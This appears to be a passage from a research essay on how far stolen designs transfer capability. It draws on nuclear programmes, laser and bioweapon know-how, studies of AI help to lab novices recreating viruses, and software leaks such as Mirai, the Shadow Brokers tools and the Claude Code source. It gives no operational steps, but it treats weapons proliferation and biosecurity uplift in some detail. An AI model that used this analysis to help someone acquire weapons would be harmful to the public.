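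The British project began in 1947 and tested its first bomb in October 1952, taking longer than either the Americans or the Soviets had. In 1944 British planners had imagined a post-war atomic research centre with fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on weapons.

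The returning scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but between them they had not seen every part of the laboratory. In some areas none of them knew how to make what they could describe. This is good evidence that compartmentalisation works, because even 20 capable people with legitimate access could not reconstruct the whole project. The scientists also found that they could not copy the bomb exactly. In 1950 the project's leader reluctantly changed the design for safety reasons, and the team altered it again the following year.

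The British case creates a difficulty for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, although they treat it as further support. The British had both written notes and experienced people, yet they were slower than the Soviet team, which had documents but no one from Los Alamos. The British had less money for producing fissile material, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Resources and political priority seem to have mattered at least as much as whether the people who knew how to do the work had moved with the design.

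As far as the record shows, France and China had no detailed design to copy and no designers from an earlier programme. France took about five years to build a bomb, and China took about nine. The Soviet Union sent two weapons designers to help the Chinese, who remembered such visitors as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the two designers went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read.

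### Khan, Pakistan and Libya

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion of the kind of uranium that a bomb needs, usually in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Khan took home both centrifuge designs and experience, and went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. What he took helped Pakistan produce enriched uranium, the scarcest thing the project needed. He is probably the most consequential insider in the history of proliferation after Fuchs.

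Pakistan also received a bomb design. China supplied the blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, according to news reports cited in *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), an article by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's work. American officials said that Pakistan needed several years to master the design, even though China had already tested it.

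If the reports are accurate, this is one of the few cases in which a country received both a proven design and the material for it, and skill was still an obstacle. That would strongly support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. But the evidence comes from officials and journalists describing a secret programme, and nobody outside it knows how hard Pakistan was trying to build a weapon from that design and material.

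Khan later built a network that sold nuclear equipment and designs to other governments. He apparently promised Libya, its most ambitious customer, a complete system for making nuclear weapons. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it was giving up the programme, without ever having had a working enrichment plant of any size. It soon handed over what it had bought, including bomb designs.

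Dennis doubts that Libya could have used the system even if all of it had arrived. It isn't clear who in the country had the skill to run it, and Gaddafi had a history of buying advanced weapons no one in his armed forces could operate. Libya would have depended on Khan's people for everything the documents left out. This is plausible, but Libya stopped before it had any material for a bomb, so it never really tested whether its designs were usable. The case is better evidence about how easily designs move between countries. The design Libya surrendered was reportedly Chinese in origin, which would mean it had passed through Pakistan and Khan's network.

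| Case | What was on paper | People who moved | What else was scarce | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Detailed description of the American bomb | About 200 German specialists, none from Los Alamos | Uranium, reactors, industrial skill | Four years, to a test in 1949 |
| Britain | A manual written from memory | More than 20 scientists from Los Alamos | Fissile material, skilled staff | Five years, to a test in 1952 |
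| Livermore | All of Los Alamos's documents | A few people with design experience | Very little | Two and a half years to a successful test, using new designs |
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and, reportedly, a Chinese bomb design | Khan, from the Netherlands | Enriched uranium, skilled staff | Several years to master the bomb design |
| Libya | Bomb designs from Khan's network | No experienced bomb-makers known | A working enrichment plant, skilled staff | Gave up in 2003 without a bomb |

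Every recipient of a design needed years, but for different reasons. Livermore lacked experience, and Britain mostly lacked resources. The Soviet Union lacked uranium and an atomic industry. Libya had the written design but lacked nearly everything else.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons had almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian programmes, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The paper also found that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists did not leave in large numbers to sell their skills abroad, as American officials had feared they would after the Soviet Union collapsed.

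Carrigan also describes how Iran had plenty of documents about centrifuges and all the materials to make them, yet many of its machines destroyed themselves because technicians made a small mistake in handling the parts. The engineers eventually discovered the mistake by trial and error, probably after losing some weeks and a number of centrifuges. Missing know-how of this kind is seldom more than a nuisance for a determined government.

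Buying modern equipment does not remove the need for skill either. Iraq spent heavily on foreign machines and software from the 1970s, and its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found it still had no finished design and far too little enriched uranium. A shortage of skilled people had held back both. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also forced the programme onto a harder route to weapons material. However, an American designer who studied the Iraqi plans thought each was better than the one before.

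### Three physicists and the open literature

The best evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from a secret experiment at Livermore in the 1960s. The laboratory wanted to know whether a small country, which it called the "Nth country", could design a bomb without stealing secrets. It gave the job to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear weapons.

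David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published sources and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the organisers worried that even a raised eyebrow might reveal something classified.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after three person-years of work by their report's count. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was more interesting. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, later told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Dobson thought their biggest advantage over the wartime physicists was knowing that a bomb could be built, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students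 Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is not convinced that the design would have worked as the team expected. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation from the public version of the report. In what remains, the reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the team's and that the team's confidence in the bomb's strength seemed unjustified. Wellerstein suspects the explosion would have been no more than a few kilotons, if there was one at all, though he admits this is a hunch. He adds that nobody built anything, and that designing a bomb on paper is a small part of making one.

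Documents released since then make it seem less likely that the design would have failed. A State Department notice published by the National Security Archive (2025) describes the design as "workable", and Frank told officials at briefings that the experiment had been a success. These are short official descriptions, and the technical judgement behind them is still secret. It seems reasonable to conclude that the design would probably have exploded, though nobody can check how large the explosion would have been.

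Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory's selection was strict and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also rejected the common belief that the secret of the bomb could reach another country on a few sheets of paper. He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought real understanding was much harder to pass on.

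The experiment and the tacit-knowledge argument both suggest that a stolen bomb design is of limited use, but for opposite reasons. If Dobson and Selden's design was sound, good physicists can produce their own, so a thief would save a new nuclear state only a few years of a few people's work. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a design leaves out much of the skill needed to build a bomb. Both can be partly true, because designing a bomb and manufacturing one take different skills, and the experiment tested only design.

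On either view, the material costs far more than the design. The experiment's report estimated that the plants to make enough plutonium would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The worst case is therefore a group that gets the material without making it. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could build a crude bomb with ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the idea. Taylor later signed a more cautious assessment that put greater weight on the range of skills the group would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research does not rule out someone building a crude device fairly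 quickly by taking short cuts.

Dennis takes a middle position on tacit knowledge. A government that lacks it will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but it will not have to give up. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay gives other countries time to respond with diplomacy or economic pressure.

Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit, because a technique that only a few gifted technicians can perform may later be built into a machine that anyone can buy. This is a problem for the idea of uninventing the bomb, since a country today would not need all the skills that Los Alamos had to develop by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that modern computers and equipment make building a bomb easier, but argue from Iraq's experience that it is still not easy.

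### What carries over to software

Some of the nuclear experience should apply to a stolen AI design. The Soviet Union gained from Fuchs's papers because it already had excellent physicists who could check them and fill in what was missing. A company or state with strong engineers could learn from a legible design which approach had worked, and avoid spending money on the ones that had not. Some of that benefit would come without any theft. Every government learned from the explosion at Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and rival developers would learn that a powerful legible AI was possible if somebody announced they had built one.

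The length of the delay does not apply to AI. Soviet workers spent much of those four years mining uranium and building an industry to process it, and stolen documents could not have replaced either. AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material is computing power, but the two are scarce in different ways. Chips are ordinary commercial goods that people can rent by the hour and use to run many different programs, whereas plutonium has few uses and most governments watch it closely.

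A blueprint also differs from a program in that somebody still has to manufacture the object it describes, out of materials that are never quite the same twice. Weapons makers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy. A computer runs source code once standard software has translated it, so a complete copy does what the original does, and a thief can use it without a machinist's skill.

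Even the designers' million-line programs are a poor analogy for a readable AI. Those programs were readable, but using them still took expert judgement, because they predicted a physical explosion and users had to know where the predictions would go wrong. If an AI program is itself the product, there is no separate object for it to describe wrongly. The analogy fits training code better, because its users also have to judge whether an expensive run will turn out as expected.

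Software also makes missing skill much easier to recover. Khariton's team had to repeat the American calculations because it could not tell whether the papers were genuine, and it could not test a complete bomb until it had the plutonium. Someone with a stolen program can run it the same day, see where it fails and try again. People acquire tacit knowledge largely through trial and error, so they should acquire it faster when each trial takes very little time or material. But the thief might be slower than the original developers to notice a fault that appears only in rare conditions or after long use.

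Tacit knowledge would still matter to someone who wanted to change the program. Livermore's designers failed when they departed from a proven bomb, and Britain's team had to do a lot of new work after altering the American design. Changing a large program such as the Oracle database can be just as difficult. But the better a legible design's developers explain how its parts fit together, the less a thief would need to learn from them in person.

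The nuclear record is therefore most useful for judging incomplete AI designs, such as an idea, training code without data, or a readable framework that still has to learn most of its knowledge. Whoever receives one of these has to supply something the documents don't contain, as the Soviet Union did. The record is much less reassuring about a program that is complete and ready to run. Governments have been able to tolerate widespread knowledge of how bombs work because they could still guard uranium and plutonium. If a powerful legible AI needed no scarce material, they would have to rely on guarding the design.

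## Laboratory skill in the spread of lasers and biological weapons

Every country that copied the atomic bomb also had to find uranium or make plutonium, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser. It cost £500 to £2,000 and needed no scarce materials, so it is a cleaner test of how much skill matters.

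The TEA laser produces a powerful beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, which many physicists had thought impossible. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each to name the others it knew of. He then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching for grant applications and papers that cited the original work. These checks found no other laboratories. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America that had helped to pass on the technique.

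Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several people had tried, and their sources included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

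One reason is that scientists left details out of their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove its authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Scientists who welcomed visitors often answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

The other reason is that the builders did not know which details mattered. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how the laser worked. One British laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, which it found impossible. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that a conversation between the two British laboratories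 would have saved about six months and £2,000.

Seven laboratories is a small sample, and most of them had little reason to persist with the papers because they could telephone somebody who knew the answer. Collins does not rule out that someone could have succeeded from the papers alone, and he accepts that a new experimental device probably suits his argument unusually well. By the time he wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university was trying to follow it but had already telephoned its authors, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. Good physicists could also manage without the Canadians' help. A French laboratory and a British one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser.

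The laser's builders could make it work without knowing why it worked, so in that respect it was more like a neural network than a legible design. Someone who stole the documents for a legible design would probably have better instructions than a physics journal gave its readers.

### Moving weapons production between sites

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better test of whether complete documents are enough to reproduce a weapon, because its designers wanted the recipients to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* how a Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons for other sites to produce. The factories received extensive written instructions and samples, but their staff could not produce either weapon until the original designers came to help.

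The team at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. Scientists from the Russian institute worked beside the staff and filled the gaps in their knowledge. But the team then needed three years of experiments and tests to adapt the process to the site's equipment, conditions and available expertise, and the finished weapon differed from the Russian original.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues that no single person can hold all the tacit knowledge a weapons project needs. Some of it is individual skill, which people may not realise they have. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Even an insider with a good memory would therefore leave with only part of the project's know-how.

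Her account draws on years of research. In an ISSF roundtable on her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, other scholars singled out her interviews with people who had worked in the Russian and American programmes. But the Soviet factories were meant to mass-produce a military weapon, and a group with smaller ambitions might need fewer skills.

The best-known smaller group is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to make and release biological weapons, but none of these attempts appears to have caused a confirmed illness or death. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it killed at least 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway.

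Aum's failure shows that money and scientific degrees are not always enough, but the reason for the failure is less clear. The same leaders paid for both programmes and kept both secret, so poor management and secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The biological work may have depended more on skills that the members lacked, or the members may have made worse choices in it. A single failure is also weak evidence about what another group would achieve.

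Secrecy probably still made learning harder. Drawing on the history of Aum and other programmes, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests that the mere threat of an inspection or police visit can make people stop work, move equipment or destroy documents. She therefore favours export controls and inspections, which interrupt a programme even if they don't uncover it.

### Kits, videos and automatic laboratories

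In biology, as in nuclear engineering, manufacturers can build a skill into a product that anyone can buy. *Tacit knowledge and biological weapons regime* (Revill, 2012) quotes a background document for the treaty that bans biological weapons, which reported that kits and other resources were letting less skilled people do work that had once required significant training. The document also described online communities where people share practical know-how.

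Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argue that changes in science and technology, especially in communications, have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. They do not conclude that tacit knowledge has stopped being a barrier, and they warn that people who ignore it misunderstand how difficult past weapons programmes were and can get a distorted idea of the threat.

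Scientists at SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs months to years to learn to adjust a procedure to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. They add that basic laboratory skill is not rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

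This fits fairly well with what happened at Stepnogorsk, where adapting the process took three years. The disagreement is mainly about whether someone who wanted to cause serious harm would need the skills that take longer to learn. Jia and colleagues think basic skills could be enough. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than on an experiment, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that most assessments of this kind consider only the first stage of making a weapon.

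Automation could also remove the need for some of the slower skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan and run experiments that users request in ordinary language. Users need much less expertise, but AutoDNA still needed scientists to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and they did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

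### Whether AI can teach a novice at the bench

A chatbot costs much less than an automated laboratory and can answer questions as they arise. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This score does not show whether a beginner could use the answers.

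Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Most earlier hands-on trials were short or had no more than ten participants. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without a teacher for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

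Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. These successes were too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The results were compatible with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of AI users succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though this fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74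 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks without a teacher or contact with an expert. None of the laboratories Collins studied had managed this with written sources. The five used established techniques rather than a new invention, and they could watch other people work on video. The result fits Revill and Jefferson's argument that communications technology has eroded part of the barrier, even without AI.

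Researchers have found much larger effects when the whole task is done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A person who can write a feasible plan may still be unable to carry it out.

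AISI is also more optimistic than Hong and colleagues about what novices can do in a laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests, and Transformer quotes its finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. Success with AI does not by itself show that the AI was responsible, because some of Active Site's participants succeeded without it.

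### Missing skill or bad advice

The Active Site results could mean either that the novices lacked practical skill that no chatbot could give them, or that the chatbots gave them bad advice. To find out which, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on one task, which began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely at a computer.

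| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right materials were somewhere in their requests. Only 21 percent of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate among those who chose correctly to 41 percent. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes.

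Even so, 17 of the 29 failed after making the right choices, so practical difficulties stopped more than half of them. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others to begin with. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect newer models to help more, but it did not test those models with new participants.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes two arguments that the reanalysis helps to separate. The first is that novices can't recognise mistakes in AI advice, and many participants did go ahead with materials that could never have worked. This problem should shrink as models make fewer mistakes. The second is that even perfect instructions don't give anyone manual skill or the judgement to adapt to local conditions. Better answers alone may do little about that.

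For someone holding a stolen AI design, the first problem matters much more than the second. Reading, running and repairing a program happen at a computer, where AI assistance has helped novices most. The thief would probably be a capable engineer, or work with capable engineers, and could judge the AI's advice better than a beginner in biology could. The Active Site trial may therefore greatly understate how useful AI would be to the thief.

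Legibility would add to this advantage, because an assistant can explain readable code to someone who has never met the people who wrote it. AISI has begun to measure a related ability in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). But an assistant can't look up what the developers never recorded, such as which approaches they tried and abandoned. The thief would have to repeat those experiments, some of which might need a lot of computing power.

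## What happened after readable and ready-to-run software leaked

Leaked software is a closer precedent for a stolen AI design than a bomb or a virus is. Outsiders sometimes get code they can read and change, and sometimes a finished tool that they can use immediately but can't easily alter.

### A leak that mostly added readability

Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming. It runs on the customer's own computer, where it lets a Claude model read files, edit code and run commands. Customers therefore already had a working copy, but Claude Code's own code was hard to read because Anthropic had scrambled it before release.

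On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its AI coding tool that accidentally included a file for converting the tool's scrambled code back into the original source code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the original contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The release did not contain the model's weights, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*.

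Customers could already run the program, so the leak mainly let them read it. This makes it a good but imperfect test of what readability adds. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the code also contained dozens of unreleased features that looked finished. Nolan adds that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in February 2025, so some developers may have already known part of the design.

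Chaofan Shou found the file and announced it on X. Within hours, developers had copied the code across GitHub, the main website for sharing software. Users had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic had the code removed, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*.

Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice that named one repository and nearly 100 copies of it. GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 related repositories, some of which held no leaked code. One developer, Theo, lost a copy of Anthropic's public Claude Code files with a small edit he had made. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

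The takedown was too broad and too late. Even if all 8,100 collections had contained leaked code, they would have been only about a fifth of the reported copies. In July, *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) analysed Claude Code from a copy still in public circulation.

### Rewriting it overnight

A rewrite in another programming language was harder for Anthropic to remove than a copy, because copyright protects a program's text but not the ideas behind it. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, the developer Sigrid Jin, writing as instructkr (2026), describes waking at 4 a.m. to messages about the leak. His girlfriend feared that Anthropic might sue him just for having the code. He had AI agents running on Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, write a version of the core features in Python, and he published it before sunrise. Jin says that 50,000 people had bookmarked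 the project within two hours.

Jin calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team describes what a program does and another, which has never seen the original, writes a new one from the description. The label is doubtful here because Jin had studied the leaked code and the work began with reading its structure.

Jin acknowledges that the version he finished by sunrise had fewer working parts than the original and could not yet replace it. The commands in his instructions print summaries and inventories of the new code but do no programming work.

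He and others were soon writing a more serious version in Rust, a language suited to fast programs. *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026), the project's own 1 April comparison with the leaked code, describes a solid core that could hold a conversation with a model and carry out basic tasks, but calls the rewrite "materially behind" the original. The Rust version had no plug-in system. It could load users' "hooks", custom checks meant to run before or after each action, but it did not run them.

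By 3 April the Rust version had grown to 48,599 lines, according to claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026). Three contributors had produced it in four days, or about 4,000 lines per person per day, far more than anyone could write by hand. It offered a model 40 tools, against 43 in the original by Barbaste and colleagues' count, but several of the tools were approximations and the code was only about a tenth as long. It had one module for checking a model's commands, compared with 18 in the original.

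These figures suggest that readable code and AI agents let a few people reproduce the outline of a large program within days. The details, including many of the safety checks, still needed work.

Many people wanted to look at the code, but there is little sign that they preferred the rewrite to the product. By June the project had more than 193,000 bookmarks, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). But its own page, ultraworkers' *Claw Code*, called it "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and recommended two other harnesses for real work. AI agents maintained the project, apparently as a demonstration of what they could do.

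The rewrite also did not come with a model. Its users have to pay for access to one from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or connect one that runs on their own computer. So Anthropic could still earn money from people who used a copy of its harness, or refuse to serve them.

### Whether competitors gained

When the code leaked, Nolan wrote that a competitor could use it to work out how the harness operated and improve its own. The best evidence on whether any competitor did so comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who compared the source code of rival harnesses in April and July 2026. They found that Codex had adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks and could now import Claude Code users' saved sessions. OpenHands, an open-source harness, had adopted Claude Code's plug-in format. It had also copied how Claude Code separates the fixed part of its instructions to a model from the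 part that changes, which makes repeated requests cheaper.

Most of this could be learned without the leak. Anthropic publishes the names and formats because people who write hooks and plug-ins need them. The leaked code is more likely to have revealed how the instructions are arranged, but the harness sends those instructions from the customer's computer, where a determined engineer could already have examined them.

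Competitors could also learn from other harnesses, because OpenAI had published the code for Codex and Google had done the same for its Gemini CLI. The code comments in another harness, Hermes, include credits to Codex and three other open-source projects. Engineers have less to gain from a leaked design when they can borrow openly from several good ones.

It is also unclear how much of Claude Code's usefulness comes from those 512,000 lines. The research harness mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines. Its developers report that it solves more than 74 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Anthropic reported 72.7 percent for Claude Code. The two results came from different models, so they can't be used to tell which harness is better, but they suggest that a very small harness can be enough for this kind of test. Barbaste and colleagues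 conclude that most of the code in large harnesses serves other purposes, such as safety and convenience.

On other tasks the harness matters much more. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, who helped create the benchmark CORE-Bench, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the benchmark's own harness and 78 percent with Claude Code. A developer with a poor harness might therefore gain a lot by copying a good one.

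To measure the effect of the leak, someone would have to run the same model on the same tasks in a competitor's harness from before March and in a later version. They would then have to work out which improvements came from the leaked code and which the competitor would have made anyway. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Mirai and the value of source code

Unlike Claude Code, a commercial product with many substitutes, Mirai was a criminal tool, and its source code attracted people who wanted to cause damage. It took over home routers, cameras and other poorly protected devices, then used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Three young Americans built it in 2016. That September it was used in one of the largest attacks then recorded, against the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. At the end of the month one of its makers posted the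 source code on a hacker forum, probably to draw suspicion away from the group.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, tracked Mirai over seven months using records of internet traffic, decoy devices, copies of the program and logs of its attacks. Mirai had infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and had then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. After the code's release, the total peaked at about 600,000 in late November 2016, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

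The number of operators may have changed more than the number of devices. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. This suggests that many people had set up their own versions, though one person could have run several of the groups. The versions competed for the same vulnerable devices.

Anyone could have recovered the finished Mirai program from an infected camera, but that copy would have received its commands from the makers' servers. The published code included the software that controlled the network, and people who understood the code could add new targets and new ways to spread. The peak in November followed a variant that attacked home routers through a different weakness and disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany.

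Not everyone who adapted Mirai was an experienced professional. On 21 October 2016, three weeks after the release, an attack on the internet company Dyn made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of the day. In 2020, someone who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty to taking part in the attack using a variant of Mirai.

The published code also helped defenders. Researchers could use it to recognise Mirai's traffic and to extract settings, such as control server addresses, from new variants. This did not stop the variants, because many owners of infected devices never learned of the problem or had no easy way to fix it.

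### The Shadow Brokers and the value of a working tool

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security specialists widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. Nobody has publicly established whether an insider took them. Most were ready-to-run programs without source code, and they worked against many versions of Windows.

Within days of the release, internet scans found one of the leaked tools installed on tens of thousands of computers. On 12 May, four weeks after the release, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used another of the tools to break into more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded payment, disrupting about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In late June, NotPetya used the same tool, among other methods, to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. A White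 House estimate put its damage at about $10 billion.

The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Both states had skilled hackers who could presumably have built something similar eventually. The leak saved them the work of finding the weakness and writing reliable code to exploit it.

Speed mattered because Microsoft had released a fix in March, a month before the leak, and each week more owners installed it. Someone who had received only a description of the weakness would have had to write a tool while the number of vulnerable computers was falling.

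People could also adapt the tools without the original source code by studying a working example, but this took more skill. Within about a month, security researchers had worked out how the tool behind WannaCry operated and written their own version for testing networks. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an American attack.

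Making a small edit to WannaCry without readable source code was quick but easy to get wrong. A British researcher stopped the original version from spreading by registering a web address that the program checked before it did anything else. Within days, copies appeared in which someone had changed the address or disabled the check. Researchers concluded that whoever made them had edited the finished program without its source code. At least one of the copies without the check could still spread, but a fault prevented it from encrypting files.

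| Leak | What outsiders received | What they still needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, September 2016 | Readable source code | Servers and vulnerable devices | Many variants over the following months, some with new ways to spread |
| Shadow Brokers, April 2017 | Working tools, mostly without source code | Computers whose owners had not installed the fix | WannaCry after four weeks, NotPetya after ten |
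| Claude Code, March 2026 | Readable source code for a program they could already run | Access to a model | Thousands of copies and a partial rewrite within hours |

Three leaks are too few to separate the effect of readability from other differences, such as the unusual power of the Shadow Brokers' tools and how unusually easy Mirai's targets were to infect. But the pattern is plausible. Mirai's readable code made it easier for many people to produce something new, while the Shadow Brokers' finished tools let others cause serious damage before most vulnerable computers had the fix. A legible AI that was complete and ready to run would give a thief both advantages.

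### Rebuilding research from its description

Jin's agents could read the original code, but they would have a harder task if a thief had only a description of the design. OpenAI researchers tested a similar task in *PaperBench* (2025). They asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch and did not allow them to look at the papers' own code. The researchers divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, many of them checked with the papers' authors, and used another model to grade each attempt.

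The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21 percent. On a subset of three papers, people with advanced training in machine learning reached 41 percent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 27 percent. The agents wrote code quickly at first but tended to stop early or fail to plan the remaining work.

Later systems did much better on at least part of the task. *DeepCode* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong, reported a score of 76 percent on three of the papers, compared with 72 percent for the human experts. This version of the test graded only the code, not whether it reproduced the papers' results. DeepCode is also a harness, and much of its advantage came from how it organised the work of existing models.

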